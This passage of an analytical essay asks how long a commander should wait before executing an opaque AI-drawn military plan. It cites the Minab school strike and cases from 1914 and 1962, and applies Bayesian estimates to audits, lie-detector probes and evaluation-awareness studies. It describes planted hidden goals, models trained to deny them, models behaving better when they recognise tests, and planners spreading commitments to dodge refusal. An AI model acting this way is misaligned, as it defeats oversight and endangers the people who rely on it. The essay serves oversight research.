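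These two moments were years apart in the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The main facts are fairly firm. An Associated Press investigation, published by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), found that at least one US missile hit the school. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Reuters first reported in March that an initial US military inquiry had also found American forces likely responsible, and Stewart and Ali (2026) repeated this in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran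 school strike*.

The death toll is less certain. The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 and some early reports said 175 or more. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and the White House rejected the UN report. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.

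*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows a wall separating the school from the compound and people standing in front of the building. Unnamed US officials have explained to reporters why the school was still on the target list, and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 summarised their account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). They said that commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and that American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Three sources told CNN that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

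AI's part in the strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a familiar kind of human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Former officers and other sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the compound probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

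Bloomberg's later sources described a larger role for the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports them as saying that Maven had included the site among its recommended first-day targets, and that some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted its recommendations too much. Some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated information, as 凤凰网's summary also says. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

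These accounts are mostly consistent. People attached the wrong label to the site, the software passed the label on, and people later in the process may have taken the recommendation as a sign that someone had checked. The last claim rests on anonymous sources, and only the Pentagon's findings could settle it. None of the accounts describes Maven as ordering the attack or suggests that the software had an aim of its own.

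The plan at Minab was therefore not opaque, since anyone who looked at a recent photograph could have judged the target on its merits, and several people could easily have removed it between 2019 and the final review. So a stopping point needs a named person with the relevant information and enough time to use it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers' windows for checking targets were "exceedingly small." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses also told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to human control when AI leaves so little time to intervene. If an officer has a few seconds for each target, the staff should not count the officer's approval as a stopping point.

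### Launches beyond recall

American crews cannot destroy or divert an operational intercontinental ballistic missile in flight, and it reaches its target in about half an hour. During the Cold War, by contrast, US bombers on alert could take off on a warning and fly to a set point, where they had to turn back unless they received a further order. A staff can apply the same rule to less dangerous operations by requiring a new order before each phase begins, rather than letting the operation continue unless the commander stops it.

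Some non-nuclear launches also cannot be undone. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, the collision left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and many are still in orbit. If a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the enemy cannot tell from radar which one is coming. Even if the launching side planned a limited strike, the enemy has to choose its response before it knows that.

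In the formula, c equals L for these steps because nothing can be recovered. Strategic Command's commander has promised to keep a human in the loop on nuclear matters, which preserves a point at which the plan can be stopped. The value of that stopping point depends on whether the human has grounds for a decision, and an opaque plan does not provide them.

### Escalation and the blockade of Cuba

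A commander who escalates may be able to reverse their own action but not restore the earlier situation, because the adversary has responded. A government can recall its aircraft after one raid, but the other government may still retaliate.

President Kennedy faced this problem in October 1962, after a reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Several of his advisers at first preferred to bomb the sites. On 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the air force could destroy at most about 90 percent of the known missiles. Bombing would have killed Soviet soldiers and left the survivors with some missiles. Kennedy announced a naval blockade the next day and called it a "quarantine," because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

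By the four questions, the blockade was much the easier choice to reverse. The navy could let ships through again within hours, and nobody had to die for the blockade to start. It also kept the air strike available, whereas an air strike would have ended any chance of settling the matter at sea. Its weakness was that it did nothing about the missiles already on the island, where work continued. (Delay can itself close off choices.)

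The Americans also knew less than they thought about the losses a strike would cause. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate. They had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, which became public only in 1992. Staff calculating L for an air strike followed by a landing would have set it far too low. This supports Mäler's advice to lean towards caution when the reversibility of a step is unknown, although nobody in Washington could have quantified what they didn't know.

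Even so, the blockade was less reversible than it looked from the White House. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The same day, a Soviet air-defence unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately. Either incident could have led to an escalation that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen.

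The blockade also took weeks to undo. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, after an American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove US missiles from Turkey. The blockade ended on 20 November. It worked because the Soviet captains stopped and Khrushchev was willing to bargain, so its success does not prove that a blockade is generally a safe first move. An accurate grade for such a step would be "reversible in weeks, if the adversary agrees."

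### Force dispositions and the German deployment of 1914

Troop movements can only partly be undone. A recall puts the troops back where they were, but it does not restore what the adversary believed before or send home the forces that the adversary called up in response. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev groups alerts, call-ups of reservists, naval deployments and similar actions as "military moves." He explains that they are expensive even if no war follows, and that they change the balance of forces. They also convey a threat without anyone having to state it, and moves that prepare for war can look the same from outside as moves meant only as a warning. Yet Slantchev argues that military threats can make war less likely than other forms of coercion would. Moving troops is therefore not always the dangerous option, but a staff should not treat it as harmless.

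The best-known claim that a deployment could no longer be reversed was made in Berlin on 1 August 1914. Germany was mobilising against both France and Russia and planned to attack France first. When a telegram from London seemed to offer a way to keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, refused. According to HistoryNet, he said that the arrangements had taken a year of intricate work, that no one could now change them, and that an army sent east would arrive as a "disorganized mob" without supplies. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different reply.

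Moltke probably overstated his case. HistoryNet adds that he did not mention his staff's plan for attacking in the east, though they had stopped updating it in 1913. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, General Hermann von Staab, of the General Staff's railway department, published a book of tables and charts after the war to show that the railways could have moved four armies from the west to the east. His book is not conclusive either, because he was defending his own department's reputation, he had no enemy to interrupt the timetable, and trains are only part of what an army needs. Germany could probably have turned its army round, but with delay and disorder that Moltke thought would be ruinous with Russia already mobilising, which would make c in the formula high but not infinite.

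Moltke had reason to fear losing time. Three days before his conversation with the Kaiser, he had warned the chancellor that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day as its neighbours prepared, in a letter published in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914). That letter was about the danger of delay, but with the Kaiser he made a claim about what was physically possible. A commander who hears that a deployment "cannot" change should ask whether the speaker means that a change is impossible or that the delay would be dangerous.

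In his telegram to King George V, the Kaiser separated mobilising the army from attacking France, two steps that had been treated as one in his argument with Moltke. Weapons and Warfare quotes him as saying that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand the mobilisation, but that he would refrain from attacking France if it offered neutrality under a British guarantee. The army could have gone on assembling in the west without crossing the frontier. Stopping at the frontier was feasible for at least a few hours, since a German detachment had already entered Luxembourg that evening and a second one soon arrived to order it back. Later that night it became clear that the British offer was a misunderstanding, and the advance resumed.

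But the German plan left very little time between assembling and attacking. It required the army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège before the main force could pass, and German troops crossed into Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilisation. The chancellor seems to have learned about Liège only at the end of July. Before then, he could have classed mobilisation as a costly but reversible warning, and he would have been wrong because he did not know it included the attack on Liège.

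### Secret access and delegated authority

Cyber and intelligence operations can be irreversible even when they destroy nothing, because their value often depends on secrecy and using them may reveal them to the enemy. In 1927 the British government read out intercepted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union changed to a cipher system that British codebreakers could not break, and Britain lost its best source on Soviet diplomacy for years. The Stuxnet software, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown flaws in Windows. After researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft repaired the flaws, and anyone could study the code.

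The staff should therefore check whether each such step only reads the enemy's systems or does something the enemy might notice. They should also count the information the plan requires them to give the AI planner. If a routing program needs the location of every reserve unit and hidden depot, a commander who later shuts it down cannot be sure the information went nowhere else.

Authority handed to automated systems can become hard to recover, even though an order can withdraw it. People stop practising a job that software does for them, headquarters reassigns them, and their records go out of date. After a month, taking back control may mean rebuilding a supply staff in the middle of a campaign. The staff can measure how hard recovery has become by periodically having people run the old system for a day without the software.

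Such a drill can mislead the commander only if the planner is disloyal. The reversal has to work when the planner has a hidden objective, but during a drill even a disloyal planner may have every reason to cooperate. Suppose withdrawing the software's control would succeed 99 percent of the time with a loyal planner and 70 percent of the time with a disloyal one. A long series of successful drills would suggest a failure rate of about 1 percent, but the correct rate to use in the formula for a disloyal planner is 30 percent. With c at 100 and L at 900, the expected loss from a disloyal planner is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 340, well above the threshold of 190. A shutdown that does not pass through the planner's software, such as a separate radio network and a switch that a person can throw, is more useful than any number of drills.

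### How reversible steps add up

A commander can approve a series of steps that are each easy to reverse and end up in a position that is very hard to leave. One reason is that small chances of failure accumulate. Suppose a plan has five steps, and the staff have a 95 percent chance of reversing each one in time. With c at 100 and L at 900, the expected loss from a disloyal planner is 140 for each step alone, which is below 190, so no step seems worth waiting over. But if the commander needs to reverse all five to be safe, and the chances are independent, the chance of success is only about 77 percent. The expected loss is then about 281, even on the generous assumption that undoing all five steps causes no more loss than undoing one.

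Another cause is that one step can remove the means of reversing another. The example's plan might run as follows, with invented costs:

| Step added | Cost of undoing this step alone | Cost of returning to the start from here |
|---|---|---|
| Move the reserves | 60 | 60 |
| Let the planner's software route supplies and communications | 50 | 130 |
| Reassign the officers who used to do the routing | 40 | 320 |
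| Strike the enemy's supply hubs | 900 or more | 900 or more |

The separate figures for undoing the first three steps add up to 150, which is less than 190. But the reserves need supplies on their way back, and after the third step only the software can arrange those supplies. The commander would have to find the officers and rebuild their picture of the supply system while the reserves sat in the wrong place. The plan therefore passes the threshold with a personnel order, before anyone has fired a shot, and a staff that looked for commitments only among the strikes would miss it.

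Several governments faced this problem together in July 1914. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and gave it again the next day. His chief of staff said he would then smash his telephone so that no one could reach him with another change of mind. Each government could still have halted its own preparations at that stage, but only by accepting a disadvantage if the others continued. Every step made it harder for a government to go back, even when another government had taken it.

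The officers who wrote an ordinary plan can explain how its steps depend on one another. If they say the reserves have to move because the strikes will draw an attack on the northern road, the staff can see what would happen to that road if the commander cancelled the strikes. An opaque plan comes with no such explanation, so the staff can read every order in it without knowing which ones support the others. They therefore cannot work out the right-hand column of the table from the plan itself.

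They also can't tell which step would serve a hidden objective, if there is one. It might be the strikes, or it might be the control of communications, with the strikes included only to make the plan attractive. An AI planner trying to avoid a refusal would have reason to spread the commitment over many small steps and leave the alarming ones until late. No public record shows an AI planner doing this with a military plan. A planner with no hidden objective could produce the same pattern, because efficient plans tend to use up the slack that makes it possible to go back.

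Even without understanding the plan, the staff can estimate how hard it would be to reverse each step. For each one, they ask how they would get back to the start with the people, transport and communications that would be left, and without help from the planner. A separate team could wargame the return. If the team cannot find a way back from some position, the staff should treat the step that leads there as irreversible, even if it looks like routine administration.

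They can then mark the last position from which it is possible to return without losing too much. In the example, this position comes just before the order reassigning the routing officers. Evidence about the planner is most useful if it arrives before the commander signs that order.

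## Estimating what a wait can reveal about the planner's motives

In the worked example, the staff have three days to gather that evidence. They can question the planner, read its internal activity while it answers, run it through simulated operations, and ask other AI systems to plan the same campaign. Carrying out a first stage of the plan might also reveal something, but it would require committing forces. Perfect tests would make the wait worth 85.5. To estimate how much of that value real tests can provide, the staff need each test's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, and a rule for updating their credence on its result.

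### From a test result to a new credence

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 2,000 planners, of which 100 have a hidden objective, to match the commander's credence of 5 percent. Suppose a test has a detection rate of 94 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. It raises an alarm for 94 of the 100 disloyal planners and for 57 of the 1,900 loyal ones. Of these 151 alarms, 94 are correct, so an alarm should raise the commander's credence from 5 percent to 62 percent. The test clears the other 1,849 planners, of which 6 are disloyal, so a clean result should lower the credence to 0.3 percent. In symbols:

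Credence after an alarm = h × s / [h × s + (1 − h) × f]

Credence after a clean result = h × (1 − s) / [h × (1 − s) + (1 − h) × (1 − f)]

Loyal planners outnumber disloyal ones by 19 to 1, so more than a third of the alarms are false even though the test is very good. A staff officer would be badly wrong to tell the commander that an alarm makes disloyalty 94 percent certain.

The ratio of s to f determines how far an alarm moves the credence. If a test raises an alarm for 90 percent of disloyal planners and 90 percent of loyal ones, the credence stays at 5 percent whatever the result.

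### Results that cannot change the decision

A result has value only if it would change what the commander does. After three days, a loyal plan is worth 90 and a disloyal one still loses 900, so the commander should execute if the probability of disloyalty is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1 percent, and refuse if it is higher.

A commander who starts with a credence of 5 percent and learns nothing will execute the plan. An alarm therefore changes the decision only if it raises the credence above 9.1 percent, which requires the detection rate s to be more than 1.9 times the false-alarm rate f. If a test has a detection rate of 15 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, an alarm would raise the credence to only 7.3 percent. The commander would still execute, so the test has no value for this decision even though it provides some information about the planner.

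For a test that can change this commander's mind, the value is:

Value of the test = h × s × L − (1 − h) × f × d × G = 45s − 85.5f

The first term is the expected loss that correct alarms prevent, and the second is the benefit the commander gives up when a false alarm stops a loyal plan. Together they give the quasi-option value of an imperfect test. It is 45, as before, when s is 100 percent and f is zero. Waiting is worth 40.5 plus the value of the test, and it beats executing now only if the test is worth more than 9.5, the loss from delay. When f is 3 percent, s has to be at least 27 percent for waiting to be the better choice.

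A commander with a credence of 20 percent is inclined to refuse, so waiting is worthwhile only if a clean result can lower that credence below 9.1 percent. If the false-alarm rate f is 3 percent, the test needs a detection rate above 61 percent to do this. A test with a detection rate of 58 percent would leave the credence at 9.8 percent after a clean result, so it has no value to this commander, though it is worth 23.5 to one who starts at 5 percent.

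Before running the test, the staff should write down what the commander would do after each possible result. If everyone expects an alarm to lead to a meeting and then the same attack, the staff can skip the test.

### Audits that search for hidden behaviours

An audit of an AI system looks for behaviour its users did not ask for. To measure how well audits work, researchers need to know what the hidden behaviour is, so they plant it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others flattered the user or made up citations.

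The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess, using a milder and a harsher method.

An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if another AI system judged any of the ten guesses right. The investigator made 16 runs for each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. This tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well.

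Results varied widely around these averages. On models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession, the best tool found 86.6 percent of the behaviours. On models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. At 22.2 percent, with f still at 3 percent, the wait would be worth 47.9, and the commander should execute at once.

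Repeating a failed audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some hidden behaviours are much harder to find than others. With ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Five runs would find almost 90 percent of hidden behaviours if each run had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, but in practice many of the extra runs would find the easy behaviours again.

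Using these success rates as detection rates requires two assumptions. The first is the false-alarm rate, which the worked example sets at 3 percent. The real rate is unknown because AuditBench has no yes-or-no alarm. Its investigator always makes ten guesses, and would do so even about a loyal model, so someone would have to decide which guesses justify an alarm. The second assumption is that the detection rate equals the success rate. It could be higher, because a commander only needs to know that something is wrong, which is easier than naming it. It could also be lower, because a staff could not treat a list of one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a success.

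Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be a problem. When one tool pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty, they often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

### Probes of internal activity

A planner has less control over its internal computation than over its words. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) as input and estimates, for example, whether the model is stating something it holds to be false. To use a probe, the staff would need access to the planner's internals, which a military that rents a closed model would have to get from the vendor.

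Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the same text. They then tested the probes on a harder problem, in which nothing in the transcript showed whether a denial was false. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but one had been trained to pursue it and was lying. The best probe flagged 94 percent of that model's lies and 3 percent of the other model's honest denials.

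Another experiment revealed a serious weakness in the probe. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for users on the free tier. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe again caught 94 percent of the false denials. When a free user asked the same question, it caught only 2 percent, which matched its false-alarm rate and was therefore no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model does not, in effect, believe that it has the goal, so its denial is not a lie.

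A staff interview could fail in the same way. Officers would question the planner during the wait, but the hidden objective might affect its behaviour only when it is directing supplies in a live operation. It would help to question the planner during a realistic planning task, with the instructions and data feeds it would have in the war.

The 94 percent figure also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers kept only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, and they could set the alarm threshold using denials they knew to be honest. A military staff has no set of known honest denials from its own planner. On five of the eight models with hidden goals, the probe ranked a random lie above a random honest denial more than 90 percent of the time, but on a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, it did so only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent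 by chance.

The rates also apply to single answers, but the commander has to judge the planner as a whole. Suppose the staff ask 20 questions and treat any flagged answer as an alarm. If the errors are independent, a loyal planner would set off an alarm 46 percent of the time. Even if the staff caught every disloyal planner, the wait would be worth only 46.5, less than executing now. The staff need a rule for the whole interview, such as a minimum number of flagged answers, and need to measure its error rates.

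### Lie detectors that track the wrong feature

Four months earlier, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models that stated a belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a balanced accuracy (the average of s and 1 − f) between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models, where 0.50 is chance. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had picked cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

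Seven of the eight hidden-goal models in the FIBS study came from this earlier work, so the better results there probably reflect real progress in probes. But even a correct accuracy figure may not be enough to decide whether to wait. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could mean a detection rate of 33 percent with 3 percent false alarms, which makes the wait worth 52.8, or 50 percent with 20 percent false alarms, which makes it worth 45.9. The commander should wait in the first case and execute in the second, so the staff need separate figures for the detection rate, s, and the false alarm rate, f.

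Some probes fail because they have learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight existing probes. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers then showed each probe a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. Seven of the eight tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. They had learned to detect whether the model was following its instructions, because the honest answers in their training data usually followed instructions too.

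Mistaking obedience for honesty would be dangerous with a military planner, which routinely follows formats and procedures. A planner could obey every instruction about how to write its report while lying about its aims, and a probe that measured obedience would wrongly indicate that it was honest.

The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and inserted both true and false answers into the same role. Cooney and colleagues' probe scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance) when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the character, but only 0.33 when both came from the character. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on examples in which the instructions required the false answer, and it scored 0.98 on the same comparison. So this failure can be fixed once someone finds it. But on a newer model, Cooney and colleagues'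 probe passed all three tests for wrong features almost perfectly and still failed in the role-play, which suggests that other misleading features remain undiscovered.

### Why a capable planner's own aims may be harder to find

Researchers deliberately trained all of these hidden goals into the models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model, so these goals may be easier to audit than one that emerged gradually over the whole of training. Some of their tools worked by recovering traces of the training material. When the investigator made one model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, a direct clue to its hidden habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers. A planner that acquired an aim without such material would offer fewer of these clues.

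Cooney and colleagues built their models to imitate one that had written instructions to hide something, and they warn that lying that arises another way could look different inside the network. They also did not train their models to evade the detectors, but a capable planner might have learned to keep its aim out of the signals its developers monitor.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. An auditor has more chances to notice an aim that influences many of the planner's choices than a quirk that appears only with one kind of user. AI investigators are also improving along with the systems they examine, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new. The best evidence that probes can work on lies nobody planted for an experiment comes from Chinese models, some of which make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated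 these statements from truthful answers almost perfectly on all but the smallest model. But the researchers knew which answers were false because the facts were public, and nobody has a comparable record of a planner's motives.

Developers have begun to impose short waits of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking skills, describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff began to use an early version widely. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but warned that the same methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. A military staff with three days would probably rely on similar tools and know less about the model than its developer did.

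### Planners that recognise a test

The staff might instead run simulated campaigns that give the planner opportunities to betray its users, and watch whether it takes any. As in a shutdown drill, a disloyal planner may cooperate if it recognises the simulation. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a loyal planner passes such a test 97 percent of the time, and a disloyal one passes 95 percent of the time because it usually recognises the test. A pass lowers the commander's credence that the planner is disloyal from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. Ten more passes add very little, because a disloyal planner would pass them all for the same reason. Three days of perfect conduct can therefore reassure headquarters while providing almost no evidence of loyalty.

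In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the job of research assistant at an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but every one that the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning, and 36.3 percent with it, that it might be in a test. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

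A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that six open models internally distinguished tests from ordinary conversations with moderate reliability, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal readings suggested the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Suspicion appeared only in the internal readings in 6.5 percent of individual turns, and only in the model's words in 0.8 percent. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer model, Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words.

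The problem appears to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. For three slightly older models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

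In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, used a single task and concerned shortcuts rather than hidden aims, and peralice calls the result tentative. Still, anyone who had seen only the labelled runs would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the label by a factor of about five.

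The staff can include this in the calculation. If a disloyal planner recognises a test with probability a, and then behaves exactly like a loyal one, the detection rate falls to:

Effective detection rate = (1 − a) × s + a × f

A hypothetical test catches 94 percent of disloyal planners that believe the situation is real, with 3 percent false alarms. If disloyal planners recognise the test half the time (a = 0.5), the effective detection rate is 48.5 percent and the wait is worth 59.8. If they recognise it more than 74 percent of the time, the commander should execute the plan now. Published recognition rates cannot be used directly for a, because they come from models that may have had nothing to hide. A planner looking for signs of a test would probably find more of them.

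### Tests that look like real work

In 2024 Chen and colleagues modelled what happens when an AI cannot tell tests from real tasks. In their model, the user simulates the task many times and ensures that the AI remembers nothing between runs, a condition game theorists call imperfect recall. An AI with a hidden objective must then weigh the risk of misbehaving in a simulation, after which the user will never deploy it, against the risk of wasting its only real opportunity by behaving. Testing can therefore expose some disloyal AIs and induce others to behave well when the task is real.

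A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a disloyal planner faces n simulated tasks and then one real one, and wants only to betray its users in the real one. It cannot tell them apart, so it has to misbehave with the same probability p each time. The staff notice every betrayal in a simulation. The planner succeeds if it behaves in all n simulations and misbehaves in the real task:

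Chance of successful betrayal = p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The planner's best choice is p = 1/(n + 1). With nine simulations, p is 10 percent and the chance of success is 3.9 percent. With 99 simulations, the chance of success is 0.4 percent. In the worked example, nine simulations would reduce the expected loss from a disloyal planner from 45 to about 1.7, even if the staff never learned its objective.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an agent able to tell simulation from reality may conceal its intentions until deployment. In the simplified model, such a planner would behave well in every simulation and would certainly misbehave in the real task, so the number of simulations would make no difference.

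The staff can easily prevent a language model from remembering earlier tasks by starting it afresh for each one and keeping earlier records away from it. Making a test realistic is harder. Souly and colleagues built a copy of a real programming tool for their tests. When the task was ordinary, the models could hardly distinguish the copy from real use, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. When the task offered a chance of sabotage, the models still identified it as more like a test. In an article on its alignment tests, UK AISI concluded that more realistic surroundings solve only part of the problem, because the task itself can reveal that it is a test.

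Military staffs may be better placed than most testers to make a test hard to distinguish from a real campaign. They already run exercises on the command systems they use in war, with invented enemies and real message formats, so a planner that has worked through many exercises might struggle to tell which campaign is real. Souly and colleagues similarly point out that a suspicious task matters less if real tasks would arouse the same suspicion. But the staff would need to have built these exercises before the opportunity arose, because a three-day delay leaves little time to build them.

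The model also assumes that the staff recognise a betrayal when they see one, which is difficult when the plan is opaque. They would need to make the harm visible in simulation, for instance by playing each campaign to the end and checking who then controls the supplies and communications. If the simulation stops before the step that serves the hidden objective, the planner will pass without having to conceal anything.

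### Agreement among independent AIs

Hill and Blair propose comparing several independently built AIs, an idea they borrow from the artillery, which fires only when separate calculations of the firing data match. The plan goes to the commander if the AIs agree, and people investigate any disagreement.

Comparing plans from separate systems is a promising way to detect a hidden objective that only one of them has. A plan bent to serve one planner's aim should look odd to a system without that aim, and two systems with different secret aims would be unlikely to produce the same plan. But artillery crews compare solutions to a problem with one right answer, whereas a campaign has many workable plans, and Hill and Blair are most interested in plans that hardly anybody would think of.

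Suppose a second AI would reach essentially the same plan 60 percent of the time if the planner is loyal and 10 percent of the time if the plan serves a hidden objective. If the commander treats disagreement as an alarm, s is 90 percent and f is 40 percent. Waiting is then worth 46.8, which is less than executing now. If the plan were conventional and other loyal AIs would reproduce it 95 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 76.7. Agreement is therefore most useful for plans that a human staff could probably have checked without a second AI.

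The staff could ask the other AIs to review the plan instead of asking them to write their own. This avoids penalising the plan for being original, but the reviewers may be as easy to mislead as the staff, and they have the same incomplete information about why the plan should work.

Independence is also hard to establish. AI developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's output. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in Meta's Llama partly by training it on conversations written by Anthropic's Claude, so a tendency can pass from one company's model to another's. Models can also share a blind spot. Hollinsworth and colleagues assumed that one of the Chinese models, used as a checker, would not flag another's political falsehoods because it would repeat them itself.

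Whatever made the planner disloyal may also have affected the second AI, which would then agree as often as if nothing were wrong. For the original plan, a 30 percent chance of this would lower the detection rate from 90 to 75 percent. That is less than 1.9 times the false-alarm rate of 40 percent, so disagreement could no longer justify a refusal and the check would have no value.

Agreement among AIs may be more informative about parts of the plan than about the whole. In the example, several AIs might all recommend moving the reserves and striking the supply hubs, while only the planner's version requires its own software to control the routing. The staff would then know which step to examine first, though the difference would not prove disloyalty. They could also ask every system, including the planner, for the best version of the plan in which people keep control of the routing.

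### The worked example with imperfect tests

The table uses the commander's original credence of 5 percent. The commander refuses after an alarm and executes after a clean result, except in the bottom row, where the result makes no difference. Executing now is worth 50.

| Test | Detection rate (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | Credence after an alarm | Credence after a clean result | Value of waiting |
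|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 85.5 |
| Probe in its better setting (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 94% | 3% | 62% | 0.3% | 80.2 |
| Audit with the best tool (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58% | 3%, assumed | 50% | 2.2% | 64.0 |
| Audit with ordinary chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% | 3%, assumed | 38% | 3.4% | 53.9 |
| Probe when the hidden goal is inactive (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 40.5 |

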